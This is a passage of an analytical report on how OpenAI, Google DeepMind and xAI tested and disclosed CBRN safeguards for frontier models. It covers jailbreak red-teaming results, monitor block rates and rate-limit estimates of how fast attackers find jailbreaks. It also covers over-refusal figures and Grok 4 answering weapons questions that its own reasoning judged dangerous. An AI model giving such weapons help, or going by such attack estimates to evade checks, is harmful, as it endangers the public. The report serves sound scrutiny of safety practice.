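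The Gray Swan result has a similar limit. OpenAI sorted the 277 reports into six groups and reviewed ten from each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI judged that its grading system had wrongly counted the other two as harmful. Even if the 58 were a random sample, a true failure rate of up to about 5% could produce no failures among them.

In a separate comparison, people who held or were studying for PhDs tried to get harmful biological help from gpt-5-thinking and o3. They judged gpt-5-thinking safer 60% of the time (95% interval 53% to 67%), a modest improvement over o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High.

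The UK institute's result is the most worrying. In July, OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven of the institute's universal attacks. In August, it wrote that the jailbreak that got past every layer "is being patched", which means it released GPT-5 before finishing the fix. As in July, OpenAI argued that warnings and account bans would have stopped an ordinary attacker from developing the jailbreak, but this argument doesn't apply to someone who gets a finished one from another person.

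OpenAI was also still working on some of FAR.AI's findings at launch, and readers cannot tell which ones. OpenAI wrote that its discussion of remaining risks covered any unfixed weaknesses, but that discussion describes only general risks, such as unclear policy boundaries and misuse through the API.

### The argument for releasing gpt-oss

Two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Anyone can download the weights, so OpenAI cannot enforce monitoring, ban users or recall the models. It therefore had to argue that the models were not capable enough to be dangerous even if someone removed every safeguard.

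To test this, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, first to stop refusing and then on biological tasks related to making threats, with access to a web browser. The resulting model still scored below o3, and the Safety Advisory Group concluded that it had not reached High. OpenAI also found that other companies' open-weight models already scored about as well on most of the biological tests, so the release would add little to what people could already download. METR and SecureBio were among the outside reviewers of the method.

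This is a demanding test, but the comparison with o3 is less convincing. OpenAI took one model's score below o3's as reassurance. In the same week, it treated gpt-5-thinking as High and applied full precautions, mainly to prepare for stronger updates, although SecureBio found the helpful-only versions of gpt-5-thinking and o3 broadly similar.

The two decisions are consistent, because OpenAI had not concluded that either model had crossed the threshold. But OpenAI was more cautious about the model it could still monitor, update or withdraw. One might expect the opposite, particularly since OpenAI treats test scores as a lower bound. The availability of similar open models is probably the stronger argument.

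### From a reference back to a full section

OpenAI disclosed less about safeguards in its later updates to GPT-5. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 11 December for GPT-5.2, includes new tests of biological ability but refers to the GPT-5 card for the safeguards. A reader who follows that reference to check how well the monitors work will find figures from July. OpenAI described its overall safety approach as "largely the same" as before, which sensibly avoids repetition but doesn't tell the reader what had changed.

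The coverage grew again in 2026. On 24 April, OpenAI added information about API safeguards to its GPT-5.5 card. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) described the first of the company's fast "Instant" models to be treated as High in biology and chemistry.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), from June, again has a full safeguards section, which now also covers cybersecurity. It fills two gaps in the 2025 cards. The description of attackers and restricted content now explicitly includes chemical threats, and OpenAI tested the monitors together. They caught 94.8% of the dangerous material in a set of difficult biological examples, but OpenAI did not publish how much harmless material they flagged. The two larger models also gained classifiers that examine the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause an answer for checking.

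OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, but it measured the best one on cybersecurity tasks and reported no equivalent result for biological questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, gives scores for three generations of models without their monitors:

| Requests | Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
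| Severe | Safe responses | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use | Safe responses | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Harmless | Not wrongly refused | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly less safe than GPT-5.5 but far less likely to refuse harmless biology requests. Astra kept most of that reduction in refusals and was safer than both. It did less well in SecureBio's separate test with safeguards on, where it refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave substantive answers to the rest, about one in six. SecureBio and OpenAI may disagree about which requests a model should refuse, and SecureBio had noted that GPT-5.6 Sol's answers varied widely in risk.

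The 2026 cards have more measurements than the GPT-5 card but less argument. In 2025, OpenAI listed the main remaining risks and gave its reason for accepting each. The GPT-5.6 and Astra cards have no such list. They report that the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership found the safeguards sufficient, based on an unpublished internal report. For the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI again referred readers to an earlier card, this time the GPT-5.6 card.

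OpenAI now publishes documents for many smaller releases. By late 2026, the updates listed on its *Deployment safety* site included addenda for minor model versions and a card for an image classifier. In April 2025, however, OpenAI considered a card unnecessary for GPT-4.1, a new general-purpose language model.

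## Google DeepMind and Gemini 2.5 Pro: a model released before its safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card three weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. OpenAI could at least argue that GPT-4.1 was not its strongest model, but Google was promoting Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet, ahead of its rivals on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google later published a fair amount about what the model could do in biology, but almost nothing about how the company would stop people from misusing it.

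### What Google published, and when

Google released the model on 25 March 2025 as Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. TIME reported that the company opened it to all of its hundreds of millions of free users within days.

When Fortune asked about the missing model card, a Google DeepMind spokesperson replied on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google had still not published the card on 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn reported the delay. Google also did not answer their question about whether the UK AI Security Institute or its US counterpart had tested the model, although it had given the UK institute earlier Gemini models to evaluate.

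Google published the first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It listed tests under Google's Frontier Safety Framework among the checks done "prior to release", but gave no CBRN results. The card gave its safety figures only as changes from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, such as a fall of 3.6 percentage points in content policy violations in text answers, so readers could not tell how often either model violated the policies.

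On 28 April, Google expanded the card to 17 pages and included its first CBRN results for the model. It revised the card again on 9 May to cover a new version of the model. The revised card mentions outside CBRN testers but reports only Google's internal tests. The Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report on the whole model family, included the outside testers' findings in June, almost three months after the model became public. It otherwise repeats most of the card's CBRN passage.

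In the April card, Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". Within two weeks it put the results in the expanded card instead, and the 9 May version no longer contains the promise. Google did not publish the regular series. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate report on its next flagship model, came seven months after the April card.

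### How Google tests against its thresholds

Under version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind regularly runs "early warning evaluations" on its strongest models. What happens next depends on the result:

1. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that the models it develops before the next round of tests are unlikely to reach the CCL.
2. If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. The plan may involve more frequent testing, new safeguards or, if the available safeguards might not be enough, a pause in deployment or development.
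3. If a model reaches the CCL, Google must develop safeguards and a safety case, a reasoned argument that they are adequate. A company governance body must approve the safety case before "general availability".

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one of the hacking CCLs, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. The model did not reach the alert threshold for CBRN.

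The first step assumes that abilities improve fairly gradually. Google relied on this assumption for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It wrote in the expanded card that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that the new model was unlikely to reach any CCL. By that reasoning, it could release Gemini 2.5 Pro before completing the dangerous-capability tests on it. But the assumption is weakest when a new model is much better than the last one, and Google later explained that it had run its full set of tests because of "marked improvements across the board".

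It is unclear whether Google finished those tests before 25 March. In April, the spokesperson mentioned development tests and assurance evaluations (checks by staff outside the development team), but not the framework tests. The phrase "prior to release" in the first card suggests that all the tests came before the release, but Google dropped the phrase from the corresponding passage in the later card. The omission doesn't prove that the tests were late. Google could have settled the question by publishing the test dates.

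### The CBRN tests and the verdict

Google combined multiple-choice questions with open questions that experts graded. Outside groups then ran their own tests.

| Test | Subjects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from three public or outside sources | Virology, laboratory biology, and knowledge related to biological and chemical weapons | Significantly higher scores than the best previous Gemini model on every set |
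| Open questions about steps towards a weapon, graded by experts | Biological, radiological and nuclear | Often more detailed and accurate answers than before, some "potentially actionable", but no consistent help past the key bottlenecks |
| Outside experts playing attackers with limited time and resources | Chemical and biological | Accurate detail in some scenarios, but steps too general to enable an attacker |
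| Structured questioning by an outside group | Radiological and nuclear | Accurate answers without enough detail to act on |

As Google explained, an attacker needs the kind of knowledge that the multiple-choice questions test, but also needs much more. A low score therefore suggests that a model is safe, while a high score is weak evidence either way. Because Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores rose, this part of the evidence became weaker and the verdict depended more on expert judgement. Google did not publish the result that would have triggered the CBRN alert, so outsiders could not tell how close the model had come to it.

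Google concluded that the model had not reached CBRN Uplift Level 1 because it did not "consistently or completely" get users through the key bottlenecks. Google acknowledged, however, that the model could lower barriers at several stages for an attacker with few resources, and that it gave "incremental uplift" over searching for public information.

That is a more demanding test than the one in the framework, which defines the CCL as significant assistance that substantially increases someone's ability to cause a mass casualty event. A model that helped with some of the bottlenecks some of the time might meet that definition. Google may have had good reasons to think that partial help would make little difference, but it didn't publish them.

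Google also pointed out that users could already have got many of the same ideas from Gemini 2.0. This is somewhat reassuring about the effect of the new release, but it doesn't affect whether the model had reached the CCL, because the framework compares having access to the model with having no generative AI at all.

There was less evidence on chemical weapons. Google did not ask its own experts to grade answers to open-ended chemistry questions, so its internal evidence consisted of multiple-choice scores. Google relied on the outside testers for the rest.

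Those testers chose their own methods and wrote their reports independently, but Google's staff rated the severity of the findings and judged whether they crossed a CCL. The testers also worked with a preview version rather than the final model. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025) announced the public release of that version on 6 May. Google did not say whether the testers had received it earlier.

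The testers could turn off the safety filters, but in its account, Google doesn't mention using a helpful-only version of the model for any of the CBRN tests. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also make its answers vaguer, so an answer that was "too broad" might reflect caution instead of a lack of knowledge. If so, a successful jailbreak could have produced a more useful answer.

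Google's June report indicated that models developed before the next regular tests were unlikely to reach the CBRN threshold. On 1 August, Google released Deep Think, which reached the alert threshold and might have reached the CCL too. This suggests that the safety margin in June was not very large, but it doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because Google may have run its next regular tests in the meantime.

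### Why the verdict left safeguards out

Google still based its case for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the model's lack of dangerous CBRN capability. Google's framework requires a safety case only for a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the CCL for CBRN misuse, so the company did not have to show that it could stop such misuse.

Both cards list the same general measures: filtering the training data, conditional pre-training, two further kinds of training, safety policies, and product-level protections such as safety filters. Google did not describe any of them as specific to biological or chemical weapons. It also did not report how well they resisted jailbreaks on those subjects or how it protected the model weights. In the Deep Think card, Google named mitigations in response to a CBRN alert for the first time.

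The technical report contains the nearest thing to a test of the safeguards. Google had Gemini models automatically attack other Gemini models, and found violations of its "dangerous content" policy at a rate of 24.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is a clear improvement, but the policy also covers subjects such as the promotion of suicide, so the rate for weapons alone could be much higher or much lower.

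Some users could also turn the filters down or off. Google wrote that its outside testers could do so "in line with what is available on AI Studio", its public service for developers. For an attacker using that service, the model's own training would have been a more important barrier than the adjustable filters.

Google followed its framework here, but a company can publish evidence about safeguards before its policy requires it. On the day Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI released o3 and reported a test of a biological monitor for it, even though OpenAI had also placed its model below its own threshold. Such evidence is useful because a company may underestimate a model's capabilities. If Google had done so with Gemini 2.5 Pro, outsiders would have had almost no information about the safeguards against its misuse.

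### The "experimental" release

On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card because it was an "experimental" release. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the card when the model went into production. She said Google used experimental releases to give limited access to a model, collect feedback and improve it before its production launch.

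Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would accept a car or plane whose maker planned to look into its safety later. After the first card appeared, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that he suspected Google had not finished its safety testing, and also suggested it might have a new policy of withholding results until a model reached all users. Google told them that any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and said it would publish a fuller report once per model family. Bankston worried that this could leave out specialised versions, which may behave quite differently from the original.

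Google's distinction between experimental and general releases has some basis in its framework, which requires approval of a safety case only before general availability. A company can also learn a lot from a limited trial. If Google had given the model to a few hundred vetted testers, writing the model card afterwards would have been reasonable.

But anyone could use the model, and an attacker gets the same help from a model labeled experimental as from a finished one. A company could also postpone its safety report for as long as it kept the label.

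The label doesn't explain the timing of the first card either. In its 9 May revision, Google said the model it had called "Preview" in April was the experimental version released on 25 March, so the April card described a model that had already been public for three weeks. Google could have published the same results at launch if they were ready, and if they weren't, Bankston's suspicion was at least partly right.

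### The parliamentarians' letter

The campaign group PauseAI called a protest for 30 June over the missing information. On 29 August, its British branch published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. TIME counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. Of these, 14 are members of the House of Commons, 22 are peers or bishops, and 27 belong to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories include Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights.

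The signatories accused Google of failing to honour the commitments it had made in Seoul, and called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked the company to:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they do so.

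The letter is unfair to Google on one point. It describes only a "minimal" card that appeared a month after the release, although Google had by then published 17 pages with test results. It also omits the June technical report, which summarised the outside CBRN tests. Google wrote there that it engages "a government body" to test models that improve significantly, but did not name the body or say that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

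The complaint about secrecy about the testers was stronger. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses Google of breaking the spirit of its Seoul commitment to assess risks before deployment, but of explicitly breaking its commitment to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in those assessments.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It said that outsiders, including the UK AI Security Institute, help check its models for safety, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis to TIME as outside testers, but said it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK institute only after the March release.

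So the institute's work could not have informed the decision to release the model to the public. This may not break the Seoul commitments, which call for companies to consider external evaluations "as appropriate". Google did not explain the institute's role until almost five months after Fortune first asked. That delay is harder to defend, because naming a government tester would not help an attacker.

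PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies' apparent violations. It had focused on Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London.

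## Google DeepMind and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: safeguards named but not measured

Google based its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the model's limited capabilities, so it did not have to show that its safeguards worked. On 1 August 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the model that tests several hypotheses in parallel before it answers. Google could not make the same case for Deep Think because it could not rule out that the model had reached CBRN Uplift Level 1. The 20-page model card describes the capability tests in some detail and names the safeguards Google put in place in response, but it gives no figures on how well they work.

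### What set off the alert

Google tested Deep Think with the same kinds of multiple-choice and open questions it had used for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think scored higher than any earlier Gemini model on all the multiple-choice sets. Experts found its answers to the open questions often more detailed than before and sometimes more accurate. But like Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not set off the CBRN alert, Deep Think did not get users past all the key bottlenecks.

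The difference came mainly from an additional exercise. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through specific attack scenarios, considering everything an attacker with few resources would need. Google then asked them how much the model would raise such an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but they thought the model gave substantial uplift in some stages compared with searching the web. Google named this exercise, together with the model's general abilities, as the main reason for the alert.

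Google described no comparable exercise of its own for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although outside testers had acted as attackers. The alert may therefore reflect a more thorough test as well as a stronger model. If so, the same test might also have triggered the alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been public for four months without any safeguards that Google described as specific to CBRN.

The experts' estimates would have helped readers judge this, but Google summarised them only as "substantial". The same card is more precise about hacking, giving the number of challenges the model solved at each difficulty level.

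A model that provides uplift in some stages may or may not have reached the CCL, which requires a substantial increase in someone's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Suppose an attack has five difficult steps and a beginner has a 20% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If a model doubles the chance at two steps, the total rises to about 0.13%, which is four times as high but still very low. The numbers are invented, but they show how experts could agree about every stage and still disagree about whether the model has reached the CCL.

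Google released the model before it had settled the question, when its outside testers had delivered only interim results. The testers found that Deep Think planned better than before and sometimes gave specific, actionable answers, but occasionally made errors that only an expert would notice. Such errors are an obstacle for a beginner, who cannot tell which instructions are wrong.

Google ran the capability tests without the new safeguards, but did not say whether it had also removed the model's refusal training.

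### Six safeguards without figures

Google listed five measures against CBRN misuse and mentioned a sixth, rate limits, in passing.

Threat modelling determines what the other measures target. Google's experts and outside partners identified the steps in an attack that are both complex and essential, and assessed whether AI could help a low-resourced attacker complete them. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Google assumed that an attacker would need many exchanges with the model. Google kept the threat models secret to prevent misuse, which is understandable for the individual steps. But it didn't say which kinds of weapon they covered, so readers can't tell whether the safeguards work equally well for all four CBRN categories or were built mostly for biology.

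The card is vaguest about the measures that block dangerous answers, which Google called "model-level and system-level interventions". The first term presumably refers to training the model to refuse and the second to separate filters around it, but Google didn't explain either. It said that these interventions, combined with the rate limits, make it "substantially harder" to extract harmful information. Google didn't report what share of dangerous requests they block, how many harmless ones they block by mistake, or whether they cover all of Deep Think's traffic, so readers can't check this claim. Google also wrote that it could update the interventions rapidly, without giving a timeframe.

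The card does include some general safety scores. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, violations of Google's content policies in text answers fell by 16.3 percentage points. The score for following instructions safely fell by 9.9 points, and Google acknowledged that the model sometimes refused harmless requests. Stricter CBRN safeguards could be one cause of these refusals. But the policies also cover subjects such as hate speech and medical advice, so neither score shows how the model handles questions about weapons.

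Rate limits cap how many questions one user can ask, and Google did not say what its limits were. Even a strict limit would do little against someone who already had a working jailbreak. At ten questions a day, a person could ask 900 in 90 days, and Anthropic expected a beginner to need only dozens of answers. A limit would do more to slow the search for a jailbreak. Red teamers on Gray Swan's platform made about 100 attempts for every high-quality jailbreak report on GPT-5 (28,367 ÷ 277). At ten a day, 100 attempts would take ten days, or less with several accounts.

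Google's usage monitoring runs offline, like the reviews that Anthropic later gave less weight. An automated system flags possible misuse, and then people, including CBRN specialists, read the flagged prompts and responses. Google uses the results to find new types of misuse and to improve its other safeguards. It doesn't report what share of traffic the automated system reviews, what share of misuse the system misses, or how long flagged conversations wait for a human reviewer. The delay probably matters most, because reviewers can't take back an answer that the user has already received.

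Google may disable an account for "egregious" misuse after human review. It didn't define "egregious", and it described enforcement only as "potential". It also set no deadline for acting and didn't mention any way to stop a banned user from opening another account. Google published nothing comparable to OpenAI's two-day exercise in banning red teamers, which was itself a limited test.

The last measure, red teaming of the safeguards, should show whether the others work. Google said its red teams try both universal jailbreaks and those that work on a single question. It didn't say how many people took part, how long they spent, how many jailbreaks they found or how many Google fixed before the launch. Google must have had some results by then, because it used them in its internal argument for releasing the model.

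AI Lab Watch complained that the card said almost nothing about the safeguards. This is slightly unfair as a description of the text, since Google gave them about a page. It disclosed that people check flagged conversations, that it can disable accounts and that it tests against universal jailbreaks, none of which it had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the complaint is right about the evidence, because everything Google wrote about the safeguards could also be true of a system that a skilled attacker would defeat within hours.

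### The internal safety case

Google wrote a safety case explaining why it thought the safeguards were enough, but did not publish it. Google applied its own rules cautiously by preparing one even though it had not established that Deep Think had reached the CCL. The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC), Google DeepMind's internal governance body, reviewed the safety case before the launch.

The RSC also gave feedback during the model's development and made the release decisions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page says the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, works closely with the RSC on extreme risks. Google did not say whether the RSC had asked for any changes to Deep Think's safeguards, or whether anyone outside the company had read the safety case.

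Readers can reconstruct part of the argument from the model card. An attacker needs many answers, the interventions make each one harder to get, monitoring eventually detects the attempts, and Google disables the account. This is plausible, but detecting the attempts and disabling the account only help if they happen quickly enough. Someone with a working jailbreak who asked ten questions a day would have 60 answers after six days, so a reviewer who took a week would be too late.

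Google concluded that the mitigations "address the risks we have identified", which could mean that they nearly eliminate the risks or only reduce them. Anthropic had at least explained what it thought its standard required, and OpenAI had listed the main risks that remained. Google did neither, so even someone who trusted the RSC completely would not know how much risk it had accepted.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the redefined threshold

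Google released its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. In a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro's dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind wrote that later analysis had "confirmed" that Deep Think was below the CCL. It gave no evidence, so readers can't tell whether the company ran new tests or reconsidered the old ones.

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold for CBRN, although it did significantly better than earlier models on questions about laboratory biology, with a notable gain over Deep Think in one set. Its virology results showed no significant change. But Google had changed the threshold in the meantime. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) had announced a third version of the framework in September. Under this version, a model reaches the CCL if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift in certain scenarios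 to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

Expected harm is the harm an attack would do multiplied by the chance that it happens. In the invented example above, the model made success four times as likely, which someone applying the old definition might well call a substantial increase in ability. But it raised the chance of success by only about 0.1 percentage points. Whether the additional expected harm is severe depends on how many people try and how much damage each success would do. The same model could therefore set off the alert under the old definition but not under the new one. But the new definition is broader in one respect, because it includes attackers with medium resources.

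Google DeepMind described the new framework as better calibrated to real-world harm. Measuring harm instead of knowledge makes sense, since harm is what the company is trying to prevent. But the company conceded that its harm estimates were highly uncertain for lack of historical data, and it didn't include them in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. It also didn't say there whether the model would have reached the alert threshold under the old definition, which readers would need to know to compare it with Deep Think.

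The verdict was based on both the new threshold and fairly reassuring evidence about Gemini 3 Pro. Experts red teamed the model in all four CBRN domains, including chemistry, where Google's own tests had been thin. They found minimal uplift over what the web already offers, mostly saved time. The model's answers about nuclear weapons were generally accurate and actionable but contained little new information.

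Outside testers reported similar results. Those who tested chemical and biological risks thought the model might save time for people with technical training, but would be of little use to others and might sometimes hinder them. Those who tested radiological and nuclear risks rated its potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels.

Google also considered preliminary results from a trial by Panoplia Laboratories. This was apparently the eight-week laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no significant advantage on the core tasks. The Gemini model in that trial was 2.5 Pro, an older model than the one Google was releasing.

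With these findings, Google went back to arguing that its model was not capable enough to pose a serious CBRN risk. It kept CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, but its case for release no longer depended on them.

### What the Gemini 3 Pro report adds on safeguards

The two documents overlap less than one might expect.

| Subject | Deep Think card, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro report, November 2025 |
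|---|---|---|
| What to block | Help that would "materially assist" a CBRN attack | Concrete help with attacks, but not generic or textbook material |
| How to block it | Unspecified "interventions" | Guardrails that "may include" query filters, fine-tuning and input filtering |
| Rate limits, offline monitoring and account bans | Described briefly | Not mentioned |
| Red teaming of the safeguards | Universal and single-question jailbreaks | The same, by internal and external teams |
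| Results of that red teaming | None | None |
| Safety case | Internal, reviewed by the RSC | Not mentioned |

The most useful addition is the rule about what the model may answer. Google DeepMind allows requests made for education, research or defence, as well as answers that are abstract or easy to find in a textbook. But all its examples concern hacking, and Google DeepMind doesn't explain in the report how the model should treat a request for a laboratory protocol that could help either a vaccine researcher or an attacker.

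Google may well have kept the monitoring and account bans, but the newer report does not mention them or describe what happens when a user keeps trying to get around the filters. The report is 25 pages long and includes the exact number of attempts Google gave each model on its hacking challenges, so a table of block rates would have suited its level of detail.

The company judged the model to be below the alert threshold, so its framework did not require such evidence, as it had not for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

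### Google's reports in 2026

Google revised its framework again in April 2026, in version 3.1. In July, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said the company would not launch a model reaching a CCL without "the appropriate mitigations". According to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), she added that its models had not yet reached that threshold. Outsiders can judge whether the mitigations are appropriate only if the company publishes how well they work.

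Google was also giving trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners more access to its models. Axios reported that Google's framework treats this access as "low-risk" restricted releases, not public deployments. This is reasonable if Google vets its partners well, but part of the protection then comes from choosing the right users rather than filtering answers.

Google reported on Gemini 4 Argon much more promptly than on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model's general release on 13 October in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Two hours later, Dragan and Popa (2026) described the safety work in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Google updated the model card the same day.

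Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also devotes much more space to safeguards than the 2025 documents did, with an eight-page chapter on safeguards against misuse that is separate from the assessment of what the model can do. The chapter distinguishes between coverage, which is whether safeguards respond to the full range of requests they are meant to catch, and adversarial robustness, which is whether they hold up when someone is trying to defeat them. This matters because a filter can catch almost every plain request for dangerous help and still miss the same request in disguise.

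The coverage tests include CBRN as a whole. The robustness tests have a section on chemical and biological harm but no separate one on radiological or nuclear harm, and the chapter explains how Google rates the severity of a jailbreak. In 2025, the company had said only that it carried out such red teaming. The report also again covers post-launch monitoring and account enforcement, which were missing from the Gemini 3 Pro report, and adds a section on trusted access.

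Gray Swan, an outside group, now attacks new models with jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons and reports how often a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed Gemini 4 Neon, another Google model, at 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. The chemical rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4%, about a quarter of Neon's.

At a success rate of 6.2% per attempt, an attacker would have a roughly even chance of at least one success in 11 attempts, if the attempts were independent. One success is far less than a universal jailbreak, and the rate doesn't measure whether Google would have noticed the first ten failures and disabled the account.

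## xAI and Grok 4: a launch without a safety report, then a short one

Google described its safeguards for Deep Think on the day it released the model, though it published no measurements of them. When xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, it published nothing about the model's dangerous abilities or how it would prevent misuse. Six weeks later, it published a seven-page model card. In it, xAI said it relied on filters to stop people from using Grok 4's strong biological knowledge for weapons, but it didn't report how well the filters worked.

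### The draft framework

xAI had not published safety tests for earlier versions of Grok either, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Its main safety document was a draft Risk Management Framework, which xAI (2025) dated 10 February and reissued ten days later.

The draft probably didn't apply to Grok 4. xAI wrote that it expected to use the framework for "future models not currently in development". According to training dates it published in December 2025, xAI began training Grok 4 around September 2024, five months before the draft.

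For biology, xAI planned to use public tests such as VCT, the virology test Anthropic had also used, and BioLP-Bench, in which a model must find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. xAI had promised in Seoul to state thresholds, but the draft has only placeholders with examples, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for VCT and 20% for BioLP-Bench. These examples look strangely low, given that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on VCT and the best AI models had already reached 35.4% by January 2025. The most likely explanation is that xAI meant to test Grok with its safeguards on, so that a low score would show that the model refused dangerous questions, but the draft doesn't make this clear.

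xAI also said that internal and outside red teams would attack Grok's safeguards, and that it might pay bounties for weaknesses. It planned to update the draft within three months. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had noticed when the deadline of 10 May passed without a new version. xAI published the final framework just over three months late, and Grok 4 came out in the meantime.

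### The launch and the criticism

Safety researchers at two competitors publicly criticised the launch. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he had been reluctant to comment on a rival but that the issue was "not about competition". According to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*, Barak complained that there was no system card or information about tests for dangerous capabilities. He added that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training.

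Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI's lack of documentation "reckless". He acknowledged problems with Google's and OpenAI's safety reports, but said that, unlike xAI, both companies at least tested their models before release and documented what they found.

Marks could see that xAI had published nothing, but he could not know whether it had run tests. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had done no dangerous-capability tests. He may well have been right, but he gave no results, and readers could not tell from his reply which tests xAI had run or whether the results called for stronger safeguards. Nolan asked xAI whether a system card existed or would follow, but the company did not respond.

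Meanwhile, an anonymous user of the internet forum LessWrong had tested Grok 4 on 10 and 11 July. The model gave detailed answers to questions about chemical and biological weapons, and the tester concluded that it had "no meaningful safety guardrails". Its visible reasoning sometimes identified a request as dangerous and illegal, but it answered anyway. By 15 July, xAI had added simple filters that blocked some queries about chemical and biological topics, but the tester found that the requests that had worked earlier still did.

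These were informal tests by one person, who did not try to get help with advanced biological weapons and did not establish that the answers were correct. The results are therefore evidence about how readily Grok helps, not about uplift. Still, Grok 4 answered people who did little more than ask, whereas skilled red teamers had needed an average of 50 hours to beat Anthropic's classifiers in its public challenge.

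### What the Grok 4 card reported

xAI called Grok 4's "expert-level biology capabilities" its area of highest concern. It tested them with the safeguards removed, both in the API version for businesses and in the version for consumers.

| Test | API version | Consumer version | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (virology troubleshooting) | 60% | 71% | 22.1% |
| BioLP-Bench (errors in laboratory protocols) | 47% | 44% | 38.4% |
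| WMDP, biology questions | 87% | 88% | Not given |
| WMDP, chemistry questions | 83% | 85% | Not given |

The comparison with experts on VCT is rough. The full test includes images, but xAI used only the text questions, and it didn't say whether the human average came from the same ones. It also didn't explain why the consumer version scored 11 points higher than the API version. But Grok 4 outscored the experts by so much that these details probably don't change the conclusion that it knows a great deal about practical virology.

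xAI described no uplift trial and no biologists questioning the model. Since it relied on safeguards, this gap matters less than what it reported about them.

The first version of the card also mentioned an outside test. AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes a paragraph in which xAI said the UK AI Security Institute had largely confirmed its findings. According to the paragraph, Grok 4 without safeguards posed "a plausible risk of assisting a non-expert" in creating a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models. xAI deleted the paragraph on 21 or 22 August without announcing the change, and left the card's date at 20 August. xAI gave no reason, though there may have been a good one, such as an agreement with the institute. The paragraph contained the card's only independent evidence on biological and chemical weapons and its plainest statement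 of what the model might help someone do.

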